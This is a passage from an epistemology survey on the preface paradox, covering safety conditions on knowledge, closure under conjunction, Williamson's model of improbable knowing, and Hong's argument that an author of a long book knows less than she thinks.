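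Shaffer's definition considers the same claim in every world, so this slip does not make her belief about 1989 unsafe. It does not make her belief in the whole-book claim unsafe either, because that claim is the conjunction of the sentences she actually wrote, and in the world with the slip she no longer believes all of them. So many of the errors that make authors modest do not make a belief unsafe on his definition, and it is less obvious than he suggests that believing the whole of any long book is unsafe.

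A broader test would count them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pritchard extended safety to necessary truths by also requiring that the believer could not easily have formed a false belief in a different claim in the same way. Under a test like this, a world in which Anna writes 1988 counts against her belief that everything in her book is true. But it also counts against her belief that the Wall collapsed in 1989, since she could easily have formed a false belief about the date in the same way. Shaffer could conclude that her belief in the whole book is unsafe and her belief in each sentence is safe only by applying the broad test to the book and the narrow one to the sentences.

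He could also argue that the author perhaps uses one method when she reads a letter and another when she infers the whole-book claim, so that a close world is relevant to the safety of one belief but not the other. Schulz (2020), in *Finding Closure for Safety*, notes that several philosophers have argued that beliefs competently deduced from knowledge can be unsafe. Schulz replies that closure survives if we describe the methods correctly.

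### Must knowledge be safe?

The discussion so far has assumed that knowledge requires safety. Shaffer defends this requirement with an argument that does not depend on judgments about examples and is meant to work on any account of which worlds are close.

1. Suppose that knowledge does not require safety. Then someone can know p even though she believes p falsely in a close world.
2. Every world is close to itself.
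3. So someone can know p in a world in which she believes p falsely.
4. This contradicts factivity. We should keep factivity, so knowledge requires safety.

Step 3 does not follow, because step 1 only places a false belief in *some* close world, which need not be the world in which the person has the knowledge. Suppose there are only two close worlds, the actual one and v, and A believes p in both, but p is true in the actual world and false in v. A critic of safety can say that A knows p in the actual world. This violates safety because p is false in v, but it respects factivity because p is actually true. The critic can therefore reject safety without rejecting factivity, even though safety entails factivity.

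Shaffer also states the argument in terms of *epistemic alternatives*, which are roughly the worlds compatible with what a person knows. In the standard models of epistemic logic, A knows p if and only if p is true in all of her epistemic alternatives. Shaffer says that a contradiction arises if p is false in a close world that is also an epistemic alternative, and that there is always such a world. But if A knows p, a close world in which p is false conflicts with something she knows, so it is not an alternative for her. Shaffer could insist that every close world is an alternative, but that would assume the condition he is trying to prove.

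The argument grew out of Kripke's remark about Nozick's analysis of knowledge. Nozick required that A believe p and that A would not have believed p if p had been false, and Kripke pointed out that these two conditions together guarantee that p is true. Shaffer treats Nozick's second condition as a version of safety. Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, explains that this condition is not equivalent to safety, because conditionals of this kind cannot be contraposed. Suppose that Boris stayed away from a party only to avoid Olga. If he had gone, she would still have gone, but it is false that if she had not gone, he would still have stayed away. In any case, Kripke's remark shows only that Nozick's conditions guarantee truth, not that knowledge requires any safety beyond truth.

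Baumann notes that some philosophers have recently questioned factivity too, though it was long treated as a truism. Shaffer (2021), in *Can Knowledge Really Be Non-Factive?*, examines proposals that knowledge requires only approximate truth. If one of them were right, an author might know a whole-book claim that was slightly false, and the knowledge version of the paradox would no longer produce a contradiction. But Shaffer cannot use this to defend his solution, since his argument for safety depends on factivity.

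### Knowledge under threat

Critics of safety have therefore looked for cases in which someone knows a claim that she could easily have believed falsely. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh offered one in 2004. I pour and drink a glass of water, correctly believing that it is pure. The person next to me has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have spitefully added a tasteless, odourless, colourless toxin to the water, and I would still have believed that it was pure. Neta and Rohrbaugh hold that I know the water is pure even though I could easily have been wrong.

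Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, also rejects safety but thinks this example fails. I was in danger of a false belief before the lottery draw, but by the time I drank, I could no longer easily have been wrong. Bogardus compares this with someone who finds a gas mask and puts it on just before poisonous gas fills the room. She was in danger a moment ago, but now she can breathe safely. A successful counterexample must therefore put the believer in danger *when she forms the belief*.

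Bogardus's own example is a variation on the stopped clock. The most accurate clock in the world hangs in Smith's office at a cereal factory. Its sensor would fail if a radioactive isotope decayed nearby, and this morning, improbably, someone has left one beside it. The isotope could decay at any moment, and when it does the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith usually arrives between 8:20 and 8:25 and looks at the clock. Today she arrives at 8:22, before the isotope decays, so the clock is working perfectly and she correctly believes that it is 8:22.

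Bogardus thinks that Smith knows the time, because she has read an excellent, working clock and has no reason to doubt it. But her belief is unsafe, because the isotope could easily have decayed a minute earlier, and she could easily have come in at 8:24 and believed that it was 8:22. Bogardus concludes that a threat to someone's source destroys safety at once, but destroys knowledge only if the threatened harm occurs. He compares the clock to a sturdy bridge with Godzilla rampaging nearby. The bridge is unsafe to cross, but it stays sturdy and can still take someone across until Godzilla hits it.

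One reply is that Smith's belief is safe but not *safely safe*. A traveller who crosses the bridge can say that she crossed safely, even though she could easily have been in danger. On this view, Smith's clock gave her a safe belief, although it could easily have given her an unsafe one, and knowledge requires only that the belief itself be safe. Bogardus answers that this misdescribes the danger. Someone sitting on a bomb that the isotope could set off at any moment is not safe just because it has not yet exploded, and he thinks the same applies to someone relying on the clock. His answer is convincing if "safe" has its ordinary meaning, but a defender of safety may use the word in a technical sense.

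A defender can give it such a sense by appealing to methods. Suppose that Smith's method is not just "looking at the clock" but "looking at a clock that is working". Her belief is then safe, because she would be using a different method in worlds where the clock has frozen, so those worlds do not count. This is the right result for Smith, but the defender still has to say how much of the surroundings belongs to the method. Baumann raises this problem with a case about masked bank robbers. He argues that if a method can include facts the believer cannot detect, it is hard to find a principled difference between the good case and the bad one, except that the belief is true in one and false in the other. If we built the truth of the belief into the method, every true belief would be safe, including the one based on the stopped clock.

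This dispute matters only if the author's book contains no errors, because if it contains one, the whole-book claim is false and factivity already rules out knowing it. If Bogardus is right, she may know every sentence she wrote even though a source could easily have misled her but did not. If a defender of safety counts the reliability of her sources as part of her methods, many of the close worlds that Shaffer relies on no longer count against her, and her belief in the whole-book claim may be safe.

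Williamson's version of safety avoids counterexamples in a different way. He relies on judgments about knowledge to settle which cases are close, so, as Bogardus explains, no example of unsafe knowledge can refute it. But Shaffer could not then use safety as an independent test of what the author knows, because he would have to decide whether she knows the whole-book claim before he could say whether the worlds in which she is wrong about it are close.

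## Williamson's argument that safe beliefs add up to a safe conjunction

Shaffer uses safety to argue that someone who writes a long book does not know that all of it is true, but Timothy Williamson, who helped develop the safety condition, uses it to argue that she may know this. If she knows each sentence and competently infers that the whole book is true, she knows that too, however unlikely it was that such a long book would contain no mistakes. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) offers this as a way to keep closure under conjunction without scepticism about everyday knowledge.

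### Why safe beliefs add up

Everyday knowledge seems to involve small risks. In *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2008) gives the example of a pen she drops, which she knows will land on the table even though it has a very slight chance of tunnelling through. But many small risks add up to a large one, and she builds what she considers the strongest case against closure from three assumptions. She assumes that people know many independent things that each have a small chance of being false, that nobody knows something that is true only by luck, and that a true claim that had a high chance of being false is true only by luck. A long enough conjunction of things a person knows has a high chance of being false, so by the last two assumptions the person does not know it.

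Williamson accepts that in extreme cases people know truths that were objectively improbable. He therefore has to deny that a high chance of falsehood always brings the kind of luck that rules out knowledge. His reason is that safety depends on whether the believer is wrong in any close world, not on probability.

Suppose there are ten close worlds and three sentences, each false in a different one of the ten. If a safe belief only had to be true in at least nine of the ten close worlds, the belief in each sentence would be safe, but the belief in their conjunction would be unsafe, because the conjunction is true in only seven. According to Lasonen-Aarnio, Pritchard at first defended a condition of this kind, which requires truth in most close worlds, before he moved to a stricter one. On Williamson's condition, a false belief in even one close world makes a belief unsafe, so all three beliefs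 are unsafe. If they were all safe, none of the sentences would be false in any close world, and neither would their conjunction. The same holds for 1,000 sentences.

Williamson and Shaffer therefore disagree less about the logic of safety than about which worlds are close. If the book contains an error in some close world, then some particular sentence is false in that world. Williamson takes it that a careful author knows her sentences, and concludes that she is not wrong about any of them in any close world. His defence of closure depends on the claim that each sentence can have a 0.01 chance of being mistaken even if no close world contains a mistake.

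### What the author's method includes

The argument so far leaves out the methods by which people form beliefs, and this creates a gap in it on refined versions of safety. Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne illustrate the gap with an example in *Safety, Closure, and Extended Methods*. Sheba sees a sheep in a field and infers that the field contains a sheep or a cow. There are no cows. The sheep nearly escaped just before she looked, and if it had, someone would have kept her from looking and told her that there was a sheep in the field.

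Sheba's belief that there is a sheep is safe because she holds it by sight, whereas in the close world where it is false she would have held it on someone's word. But suppose we describe her method for the conclusion as inferring it from her belief that there is a sheep. She would have used the same method in the close world, where the conclusion would have been false. On this description, she knows the premise but not the conclusion she competently inferred from it.

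Williamson's remedy is to describe the method more fully. When someone competently infers a conclusion, her method for believing it includes her method for believing each premise. Goldstein and Hawthorne call this principle Extended Methods. Sheba's method is to see a sheep and then infer that there is a sheep or a cow, so she does not use it in the world where she relies on testimony.

With this principle, the argument for closure works. Suppose the author's belief in each sentence is safe. In any close world where she believes the whole-book claim by the same method, she also believes each sentence by the same method she actually uses. Those beliefs are true there because they are safe, so the whole-book claim is true too. On this principle, her method for the whole-book claim is extremely specific. It consists of reading this letter, trusting that colleague about a date, and so on through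 1,000 sentences, and then inferring the whole-book claim from them.

Schulz, who also saves closure in this way, argues that we should distinguish methods partly by facts outside the believer's mind. That reopens the question of how much of the believer's surroundings belongs to her method. The appeal to methods also weakens the familiar argument for safety that safety preserves closure and Nozick's condition does not. Zhao's *Sensitivity, Safety, and Epistemic Closure* argues that once both conditions take methods into account, neither has an advantage on closure.

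Goldstein and Hawthorne think Extended Methods makes one kind of knowledge far too easy to get. Suppose Anna read in a newspaper that the Wall collapsed in 1989 and believes it for that reason, but has no idea how she came to believe it. She reads tea leaves and concludes from them that her source was a newspaper. She can then reason as follows.

1. She combines her two beliefs and infers that the Wall collapsed in 1989 and that she believes this because of a newspaper.
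2. By Extended Methods, her method for this conjunction includes believing the date because of a newspaper.
3. From the conjunction she infers its second half, that she believes the date because of a newspaper. Her method for this belief includes everything in her method for the conjunction.
4. So in any world in which she holds this last belief by the same method, she does believe the date because of a newspaper, and the belief is true.

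Her last belief is therefore safe, although it came from reading tea leaves. If safety were sufficient for knowledge, she would know where she had learned the date. A defender can answer that safety is only necessary for knowledge, and that beliefs based on tea leaves fail to be knowledge for other reasons. Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that this does not avoid the problem, and it is in any case odd to call her belief safe.

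They also consider restricting the principle, so that a conclusion inherits the methods for its premises only if the believer knows all of them. Closure survives, since it concerns only premises that a person knows. But the restricted principle rules out too much knowledge. In their example, Alice learns from a reliable source that three of her brothers went to the movies, and concludes from tea leaves that the fourth went too, which happens to be true. She infers that all four went, and from that she infers that at least three did. Surely she knows that at least three went. But because she does not know one of her premises, the restricted principle leaves the reliable testimony out of her method. The safety of her belief then depends partly on worlds in which she relied on tea leaves for all four brothers, and the belief comes out unsafe. Similarly, suppose an author infers from all 1,000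 of her sentences that at least 990 of them are true. If there is a single sentence she does not know, the restricted principle could imply that she does not know this conclusion either.

### Exactly when closure holds

In *Safety's coordination problems*, Julien Dutant and Sven Rosenkranz (2024) worked out how much a defender of safety needs to assume. A belief's *counterparts*, in their terms, are the beliefs similar enough to it to count for its safety, so a belief is safe if all its counterparts are true. They proved that closure holds, whatever the beliefs are about, exactly when every inference meets this condition: each counterpart of the person's belief in the conclusion follows logically from counterparts of her beliefs in the premises that she holds in the same world.

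Suppose an author has written a two-sentence pamphlet, checked both sentences, and inferred that both are true. The table describes three close worlds in which she also believes that both are true.

| World | Why she believes that both sentences are true | Her beliefs about each sentence | Could she be wrong only about the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | She checked both and drew the inference | As in the actual world | No |
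| v₂ | Her editor told her so | As in the actual world | No |
| v₃ | Her editor told her so | An assistant wrote the second sentence and she has not read it | Yes |

If her belief in v₃ is similar enough to count, closure can fail. The second sentence might be false in v₃, where she has no belief about it on its own, so her beliefs about the individual sentences could both be safe while her belief about the pair is not. Extended Methods prevents this by excluding v₃, since she does not draw the inference there. But it excludes v₂ for the same reason, and v₂ does not threaten closure. As Dutant and Rosenkranz point out, the principle is therefore sufficient for closure but stronger than necessary. A defender of Williamson who worries about Anna's tea leaves could look for a weaker principle that still meets the condition.

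Closure also holds for the broader kind of safety that counts slips such as Anna's 1988, because in the world where she slips, her belief about the whole book still follows from her beliefs about its sentences.

### From the book back to its sentences

Dutant and Rosenkranz's main objection concerns the reverse direction. Suppose someone believes a conjunction only because she inferred it from its parts. If she knows the conjunction, it seems she must already have known each part.

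Dutant and Rosenkranz's example is a county full of barn façades, which look just like barns from the road. You happen to be looking at a real barn. You believe that it is a barn and that it has a door, and you infer that it is a barn with a door. On the usual view, you do not know that it is a barn, since you could easily have been looking at a façade. If you could still come to know that it is a barn with a door, you could then infer that it is a barn, and so learn this in two trivial steps, which nobody should allow. They conclude that anyone who thinks people can learn the parts of a conjunction by inferring them from it must also accept the reverse principle.

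Safety does not guarantee the reverse principle, that each part of a safely believed conjunction is safely believed, because people do not always draw the inferences they could. The historian relied on an old trade directory when she wrote that a village had two bakeries at the end of 1912. Suppose that the family who owned the struggling bakery later paid for her research. If the bakery had closed, she would have had no funding and would have published only a short article that included the sentence about the bakeries. In that close world she falsely believes the sentence, but she has no belief about a whole-book claim because she has written no book. So if all her other sentences are safe, her belief in the whole-book claim is safe, although her belief about the bakeries is not. She can even infer from the whole-book claim that there were two bakeries. With Extended Methods this new belief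 is safe, although the old one with the same content was not.

A defender of safety could try to close the gap by treating every counterpart of a premise belief as a counterpart of the conclusion belief, so that the world with the short article counts against the whole-book claim. But similarity is symmetric, so the conclusion belief would also count as similar to each premise belief. Suppose you know that a building has a door, wrongly believe that it is a barn, and infer that it is a barn with a door. This false conclusion would count as similar to your belief about the door, which would therefore be unsafe. Likewise, if an author inferred the whole-book claim and a single sentence was false, she would know none of the other 999.

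Dutant and Rosenkranz examine a weaker repair, which requires only that if someone could easily have been wrong about a premise, she could also easily have been wrong about it while drawing the same kind of inference. The barn case meets this requirement, since you could easily have looked at a façade with a door. Their counterexample is a diner who thinks that any cookie served after a meal is a fortune cookie. The diner finds a message in one and infers that it is a fortune cookie with a message in it. The diner could easily have been wrong that a cookie was a fortune cookie, but not after finding a message in it, because a cookie with a message in it has to be a fortune cookie. This case therefore doesn't meet the requirement.

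They suggest replacing similarity with a relation that is not symmetric, such as being at least as normal as another belief. Beliefs formed in normal circumstances would then count as counterparts of beliefs formed in abnormal circumstances, but not the other way round. They leave open whether this works, and the resulting condition would no longer be a safety condition in their sense.

The objection is strongest against philosophers who hold that knowledge is simply safe belief. Someone who treats safety as one necessary condition among others can add that nobody gains knowledge of a conjunction by inferring it from a part she does not know. On this view the historian does not know the whole-book claim, but safety no longer explains why, and explaining such general facts about knowledge was one of safety's main attractions. The objection does not affect Williamson's inference from the sentences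 to the book, which runs in the other direction.

### Slips in a long deduction

Even if every sentence is safe, the author could make a mistake in combining them. Lasonen-Aarnio points out that a competent reasoner can have a small chance of going wrong, just as someone with good eyesight can. An author who conjoins 1,000 sentences one at a time needs 999 steps. If each step independently has a 0.999 chance of going right, the chance that they all do is about 0.37.

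Lasonen-Aarnio argues that this problem also affects inferences from a single premise. Suppose a mathematician starts from a theorem she knows, which has no chance of being false, and makes a long series of deductions, each with a very slight risk of a slip. She makes no mistakes and arrives at another truth. If closure holds at every step, she knows the conclusion. But she had a high chance of ending up with a falsehood, so it seems to be luck that she did not. Kyburg gave up closure only for inferences from several premises, so his solution does not cover this case.

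Risks in the premise and in the inference can also combine. In Lasonen-Aarnio's example, a safe belief needs to be true in at least 90% of close worlds. Someone's premise is true in exactly 90% of them and, independently, her inference from it is correct in 90%. Both meet the threshold, but she starts from a true premise and reasons correctly in only 81% of the worlds, and her belief in the conclusion is unsafe.

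Lasonen-Aarnio rejects the natural reply that closure should apply only to perfect reasoners. She compares it to solving a sceptical puzzle about perception by considering only people who never misperceive anything. She suggests that a person gains knowledge by deduction only if the total risk from the premises and the reasoning is small enough. A long book's author would not meet that condition, so she would not know the whole-book claim even if she knew every sentence and combined them without a mistake.

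Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, replies that the reasoner does know the conclusion. On her evidence, it is very probable that she reasoned competently at any given step, but very improbable that she did so at every step. In fact she did, so she knows the conclusion even though, on her evidence, she probably doesn't know it. For Williamson, as Dutant and Rosenkranz explain, competent inference is safe inference, so safe steps add up in the same way as safe beliefs. Lasonen-Aarnio would object that a reasoner with a high chance of slipping somewhere could easily have slipped. The reply therefore has the same weak point as the argument about the sentences, because both separate what could easily happen from what is likely to happen.

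### Knowing something that one probably does not know

Williamson calls it *improbable knowing* when someone knows a claim even though it is almost certain, on her evidence, that she does not know it. He developed the idea with a case about a clock.

Imagine seeing, from some distance, a dial with no marks and a single hand. You can tell the hand's position only to within five minutes either way. If it points to four o'clock, you know only that it is between 3:55 and 4:05. If it had pointed to 3:59, you would have known only that it was between 3:54 and 4:04, so you would not have known that it was between 3:55 and 4:05. The same goes for every position except four o'clock exactly. If the hand can stop only at positions one second apart, there are 601 positions from 3:55 to 4:05 inclusive, and on your evidence the hand is equally likely to be at any of them. You know that it is between 3:55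 and 4:05 only if it is at four o'clock. So you do know this, but the probability on your evidence that you know it is 1/601.

Williamson notes that we cannot avoid the result by setting a higher standard for knowledge. If you needed a margin of ten minutes, you could rule out fewer positions, and the probability would fall further. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman criticised the example in 2011, assuming that positions you cannot tell apart must look the same to you. Williamson answers that they may look different in ways you cannot distinguish.

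Williamson applies the same idea to a preface. The author has carefully checked each of many historical claims, all of which are true, and she infers their conjunction. To model her position, he gives each sentence its own scale. We can choose the numbers to match the book of 1,000 sentences.

1. Each sentence has a scale from 0 to 198, which represents how well things stand with it. The sentence is false at 0 and true everywhere else.
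2. The author cannot rule out any position within 99 points of the actual one. She therefore knows a sentence only if its position is above 99, since otherwise she cannot rule out 0.
3. In the actual world every sentence is at 198, so she knows all of them. For all she knows, each could be anywhere from 99 to 198, which is 100 positions.
4. At 99 of those 100 positions she would know the sentence, and at position 99 she would not. On her evidence, the probability that she knows it is therefore 0.99.
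5. The scales are independent, so the probability that she knows all 1,000 sentences is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so anything she knows has probability 1 on her evidence.

| Claim | Probability on her evidence |
|---|---|
| A particular sentence is true | 1 |
| She knows that sentence | 0.99 |
| The whole-book claim is true | 1 |
| She knows the whole-book claim | 0.00004 |
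| The preface claim is true | 0 |

The table shows why people hesitate to say that she knows the whole-book claim. Williamson thinks we are tempted to assume that people can usually tell what they know. We say that someone knows a claim when it is very probable that she does, and that she doesn't when it is very improbable. We therefore judge that the author knows each sentence but not the conjunction, so closure appears to fail. In the model, closure holds and our judgement about the conjunction is wrong. The author's modesty is reasonable to the extent that she has excellent evidence that she does not know the whole-book claim.

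An author who knows that she knows each sentence may also be able to know that she knows the whole-book claim, and the probability that she knows the whole-book claim is then 1. But the same pattern can return one level up, because she may know that she knows the whole-book claim while it is almost certain, on her evidence, that she does not know that she knows it.

### What is hard to accept

Williamson's model shows that closure is compatible with our reluctance to say that the author knows, but it does not show that any real author is in this position. As he admits, the model assumes closure, and he intends it only to show that we should expect cases like the preface even if closure is true. He leaves open how often people know something despite strong evidence that they don't.

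The model also explains less about prefaces than it first appears to. The author can sensibly write that she probably does not know that the book is free of errors. But Makinson's author, like Wilder, says that there *are* errors, and in the model this claim has a probability of 0 on her evidence. Even if she knows that each of her twenty earlier books contained about ten errors, her total evidence rules out an error in the twenty-first if she knows every sentence in it. Pollock also arrived at a probability of zero, by a different argument, and it is no easier to believe here. Hong notes that on this view of evidence, an author who really knew every claim in her book should be extremely confident that none were false. Otherwise she is a less careful thinker than she is supposed to be in the story.

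Williamson could say that the author who admits to errors has a good excuse but is not justified. He makes this distinction for people who fail to act on what they know because their evidence strongly suggests that they don't know it. But Makinson claimed more than a good excuse for his author, whom he considered eminently rational.

A related difficulty is that "Everything in this book is true, and I do not know that it is" has a probability of 0.99996 on the author's evidence, because the first half is certain and the second almost certain, yet nobody could sensibly put it in a preface. Williamson uses examples of this form against the threshold view of belief, which would allow her to believe the sentence. Defenders of that view may reply that the fault could lie with the account of evidence that makes such a sentence almost certain. But dropping the identification of evidence with knowledge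 does not help Williamson's author much. If her evidence consisted only of her sources, and each source made the sentence it supports 0.99 probable, the claim that the whole book is true would have a probability of about 0.00004, and the claim that she knows it could not be more probable than that.

Finally, improbable knowing of the whole-book claim can arise only if the book contains no errors, which is very rare for a book of this length. If it contains any, the modest preface is correct. This leaves open how many of the true sentences in an ordinary flawed book its author knows, and closure raises a problem there too.

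## Hong's argument that the author knows less than she thinks

Nearly every long book contains errors, so its author cannot know that every sentence in it is true. Hong argues that, contrary to the natural view, she does not know all the true ones either, and that the rest of us also know much less than we suppose. An earlier version of the preface paradox, framed in terms of knowledge, anticipated his argument.

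### Hawthorne's friends

Hawthorne (2004), in *Knowledge and Lotteries*, examined a conflict in what we ordinarily say. We deny that anyone knows a given lottery ticket will lose, but we say we know everyday things that imply it. Benton, in *Lotteries and Prefaces*, describes two of Hawthorne's cases that extend the conflict to long lists.

In one case, many of your friends tell you that they will attend a philosophy conference, and all of them do. You seem to know of each friend that they will come, but few people would say that you can combine these beliefs and know that all of them will. In the other case, Joe has thousands of friends and knows of each one that they cannot afford an African safari this year. Each friend holds a ticket in the same lottery. Only one ticket belongs to someone else, and it happens to win. If closure under conjunction holds, Joe can conclude that none of his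 friends will win, and therefore that the one remaining ticket holder will. Hawthorne thought it crazy to say that Joe could know this without inside information.

### Xin's book

Unlike the listener in the conference case, whose beliefs are all true, Hong's author, Xin, has one false belief. She writes a book of a great many things she takes herself to know, such as that there is a dog in her backyard, that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and that the square root of 2 is irrational. She expects the book to contain at least one mistake and probably more. Then God tells her that every claim in it is true except one. Xin is delighted and thinks she knew more than she had realised.

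Suppose the book has 1,000 sentences, of which only s₁₀₀₀ is false. If Xin knows the 999 true sentences and knows that exactly one of the 1,000 is false, she can deduce that the false one is s₁₀₀₀. This seems absurd, because she has not checked anything and God did not tell her where the mistake was.

Hong traces the absurdity to four assumptions.

- **Closure:** Someone who knows each of several claims is in a position to know, by deduction, anything that follows from them. This covers every valid conclusion, not just the conjunction.
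- **Xin Knows A Lot:** She knows each of the true sentences, s₁ to s₉₉₉.
- **Xin is Fallible:** She does not know that s₁₀₀₀ is false. In fact, she believes that it is true.
- **No Loss, No Gain:** She could learn that exactly one sentence is false without losing her knowledge of any true sentence, and without being put in a position to know that s₁₀₀₀ is false.

The assumptions conflict as follows.

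1. Xin knows s₁ to s₉₉₉, and then learns that exactly one of the 1,000 sentences is false.
2. If she loses no knowledge, she now knows s₁ to s₉₉₉ and also knows that exactly one sentence is false.
3. By Closure, she is in a position to know that s₁₀₀₀ is false.
4. She did not know this before, so she has gained it.

The news must therefore either make her lose some knowledge or let her know which sentence is false. No Loss, No Gain rules out both, so Hong rejects Xin Knows A Lot.

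The argument shows only that there is at least one true sentence that Xin does not know, but we can extend it to show that there are many. Suppose that she knew 990 of the true sentences. By Closure she could then know that the mistake was among the other ten, although the probability of this is only 0.01 if all the sentences are equally well supported. If she knew 500 of them, she could know which half of the book contained the mistake. Hong calls his conclusion "Socraticism", the view that we do not know a lot. He applies it to everyone, because anyone who has spent a week reading the news and talking to friends has also picked up many beliefs, probably including at least one false one.

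### However safe each belief is

Hong says very little about how Xin formed her beliefs. Even if we suppose that her beliefs in the true sentences are as safe as we like, the four assumptions still conflict.

Safety even seems to support the absurd deduction. Suppose Xin's beliefs in s₁ to s₉₉₉ are all safe, and her belief that exactly one sentence is false is also safe. On Williamson's account, whatever she competently deduces from safe beliefs is safe, so her conclusion that s₁₀₀₀ is false would be safe. A defender of safety could reply that not all 999 beliefs can be safe in a book that was so likely to contain errors, but this reply requires a connection between probability and safety that Williamson rejects.

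A broader safety condition, which also counts false beliefs in other claims if they were formed in the same way, has the opposite result. Xin's belief in s₁₀₀₀ is actually false, so every belief she formed in the same way would be unsafe. If she took s₁₀₀₀ and 200 other sentences from the same kind of source, she would know none of them. Neither condition explains how she could know most of her sentences and still be unable to work out which one is false.

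### Why the news should not destroy her knowledge

One might answer that Xin knew all the true sentences until God spoke and then lost some of that knowledge. Hong replies that if someone knows a claim, evidence that makes the claim more probable does not destroy that knowledge.

God's news makes every sentence in Xin's book more probable. Suppose the sentences are independent and each has a 0.99 probability of being true. She should expect ten errors, and the chance of exactly one is only about 0.0004, so she is right to be surprised. Once she learns there is exactly one, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 sentences, so the probability that each is true rises to 0.999. In a much shorter book, the same news would make each sentence less probable.

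| Claims in the book | Expected errors | Probability of each claim before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

It is not surprising that an author of three claims would lose her knowledge, since she should now be much less confident of each. Xin, by contrast, should be more confident than ever.

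Hong also imagines asking 1,000 reliable friends whether they will come to his birthday party. Half say yes and half say no, and he expects a few to change their minds. Suppose he knows that John will come because John told him so, and then learns that only one of the 1,000 will change their mind. It would be strange if he stopped knowing that John will come because he learned that fewer friends will change their minds than he expected.

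### Replies from those who think she loses knowledge

Praolini (2019), in *No Justificatory Closure without Truth*, had already used a very similar case, the omniscient referee, to argue that either closure fails for justified belief or only true beliefs can be justified. The second option does not help with Xin, because Hong assumes only that she knows the sentences that are true.

When Praolini objected that the referee does not single out any claims, Smith replied that the report may count equally against all of them, but the least justified claims lose their justification first. A defender of Xin's knowledge could say the same about God's news.

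This does not work well for knowledge. If Xin stopped knowing only her few weakest true sentences, she could still know by Closure that the mistake was either one of them or s₁₀₀₀. That claim would be very improbable, as the similar claim was for Smith's author when she gave up only her four weakest sentences. Xin could avoid this result only by losing nearly all her knowledge, which, as Hong says, would mean that her knowledge was very fragile.

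But Hong's principle about evidence has exceptions. Suppose someone believes that only two tickets were sold in a raffle, and a newsreader announces that hers has lost. She now knows that it lost, and the probability that it did is, say, 0.99. She then learns that the newsreader was reading from a random script, but also that the raffle had 10,000 tickets, so the probability that hers lost is now 0.9999. Most people would say that she no longer knows it lost, because she has only the odds to go on. So evidence can destroy knowledge of a claim while making the claim more probable. Hong can answer that she lost her source, whereas God's news leaves all of Xin's sources in place. This is a fair reply, but it requires a narrower principle than the one he states.

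Hong mentions another possible explanation, from Jennifer Nagel. If someone reminds you of the small chance that the Pope has just died of a heart attack, you may start to think more reflectively and stop judging that you know who the Pope is, without becoming any less confident. But Nagel points out that you may have known all along and now find it harder to recognise that you do.

Even if the news destroyed some of Xin's knowledge, there would still be a problem about what she knew before. If she knew all 999 true sentences, then by Closure she was in a position to know their conjunction. Given her sources, the conjunction's probability was about 0.00004, so she was apparently justified in believing it false. Hong finds it very plausible that nobody can know a claim they are justified in believing false.

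### Replies from those who think she can deduce the mistake

Others may accept that Xin can work out that s₁₀₀₀ is false. If her evidence is whatever she knows, as Williamson holds, this claim has a probability of 1 once she hears the news. They can add that the deduction seems absurd only because it is a case of improbable knowing.

Hong doubts that whatever we know is part of our evidence. Suppose Anne has seen 1,000 emeralds, all green, and knows by induction that all emeralds are green. Bill has seen the same emeralds and 1,000 more green ones, and knows it too. Bill seems to have more evidence than Anne. But if knowledge is evidence, each already has the claim itself as evidence, so it has a probability of 1 for both. It would also be hard to explain why anyone should test a hypothesis she already knows to be true.

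*Rational Inconsistency Against Infallibilism* applies a related objection to a set of 100 letters from relatives, each reporting someone's death. You learn that exactly one letter contains an error, but not which one. The error is in fact Cousin Zelda's report that Alice has died. Clayton Littlejohn holds that you can still know what the other 99 letters told you. If everything you know has a probability of 1, your evidence then makes it certain that Alice has not died. But you had no more reason to doubt Zelda's letter than any other, so it seems absurd that the probability of Alice's death should now be 0. We can't explain this absurdity by saying that we are really thinking of the probability that you *know* that Alice has died. You can know it only if it is true, so that probability is also 0.

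Another difficulty is that Xin believes s₁₀₀₀ as firmly as the rest, so she has no special reason to set it aside and reason from the other 999. She could just as well set aside s₄₁₂ and conclude that it is false. She has 1,000 arguments of this form, which all look equally good to her, but only one has premises that are all true. Anyone who thinks she can deduce the mistake has to say that this argument would give her knowledge if she happened to choose it. Sean Donahue accepts that an author may know such a conclusion although it is unreasonable for her to believe it. Hong thinks this makes knowledge far too easy to get.

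### Knowledge relative to a question

Hong's own answer is a form of *contextualism*, the view that "knows" can express different relations in different conversations, much as "local" can pick out different places. Contextualists commonly say that the standard for knowledge is higher when we discuss scepticism than in everyday life. This does not help with Xin, because we can suppose that her true beliefs are all equally well supported, so at any given standard she knows either all of the true sentences or none.

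David Lewis proposed that someone knows a claim if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those we are properly ignoring. Hawthorne suggested that if a claim is probable enough, we cannot properly ignore every way in which it could be true. After God's news, the probability that the mistake is somewhere in s₁ to s₉₉₉ is 0.999. If "probable enough" means 0.9, Xin can properly ignore at most 100 of the 999 ways this could be true.

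Hong thinks this comes close but is not enough, because Xin's evidence might rule out the possibilities she is not ignoring. Suppose a friend emails Xin a program that prints the text of *Hamlet*, then wonders aloud whether the program she sent was a random text generator by mistake. Xin can no longer ignore that possibility, but she can rule it out by running the program a few times. So Hong limits how much a person can *rule out* at once.

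On his account, knowledge is always relative to a question, which divides the possibilities into answers. "Is s₁ true?" has two answers, and "Which ticket will win?" has as many as there are tickets. Two rules determine what a person knows relative to a question.

1. She can rule out an answer if the true answer is more than ten times as probable.
2. The answers that she has not ruled out must have a total probability above 10/11, or about 0.91. If they do not, she has to restore the most probable of the others until they do.

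She knows whatever holds on all the answers that remain. Knowledge under these rules does not require certainty.

Without the second rule, someone could come to know that it is raining just by asking a more detailed question. Suppose that the probability of rain is 0.51 and that ten other kinds of weather have a probability of 0.049 each. Relative to "Is it raining?", nobody knows that it is, because 0.51 is less than ten times 0.49. But relative to "What is the weather?", rain is more than ten times as probable as any other answer, so without the second rule it would count as known.

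### How much Xin can know at once

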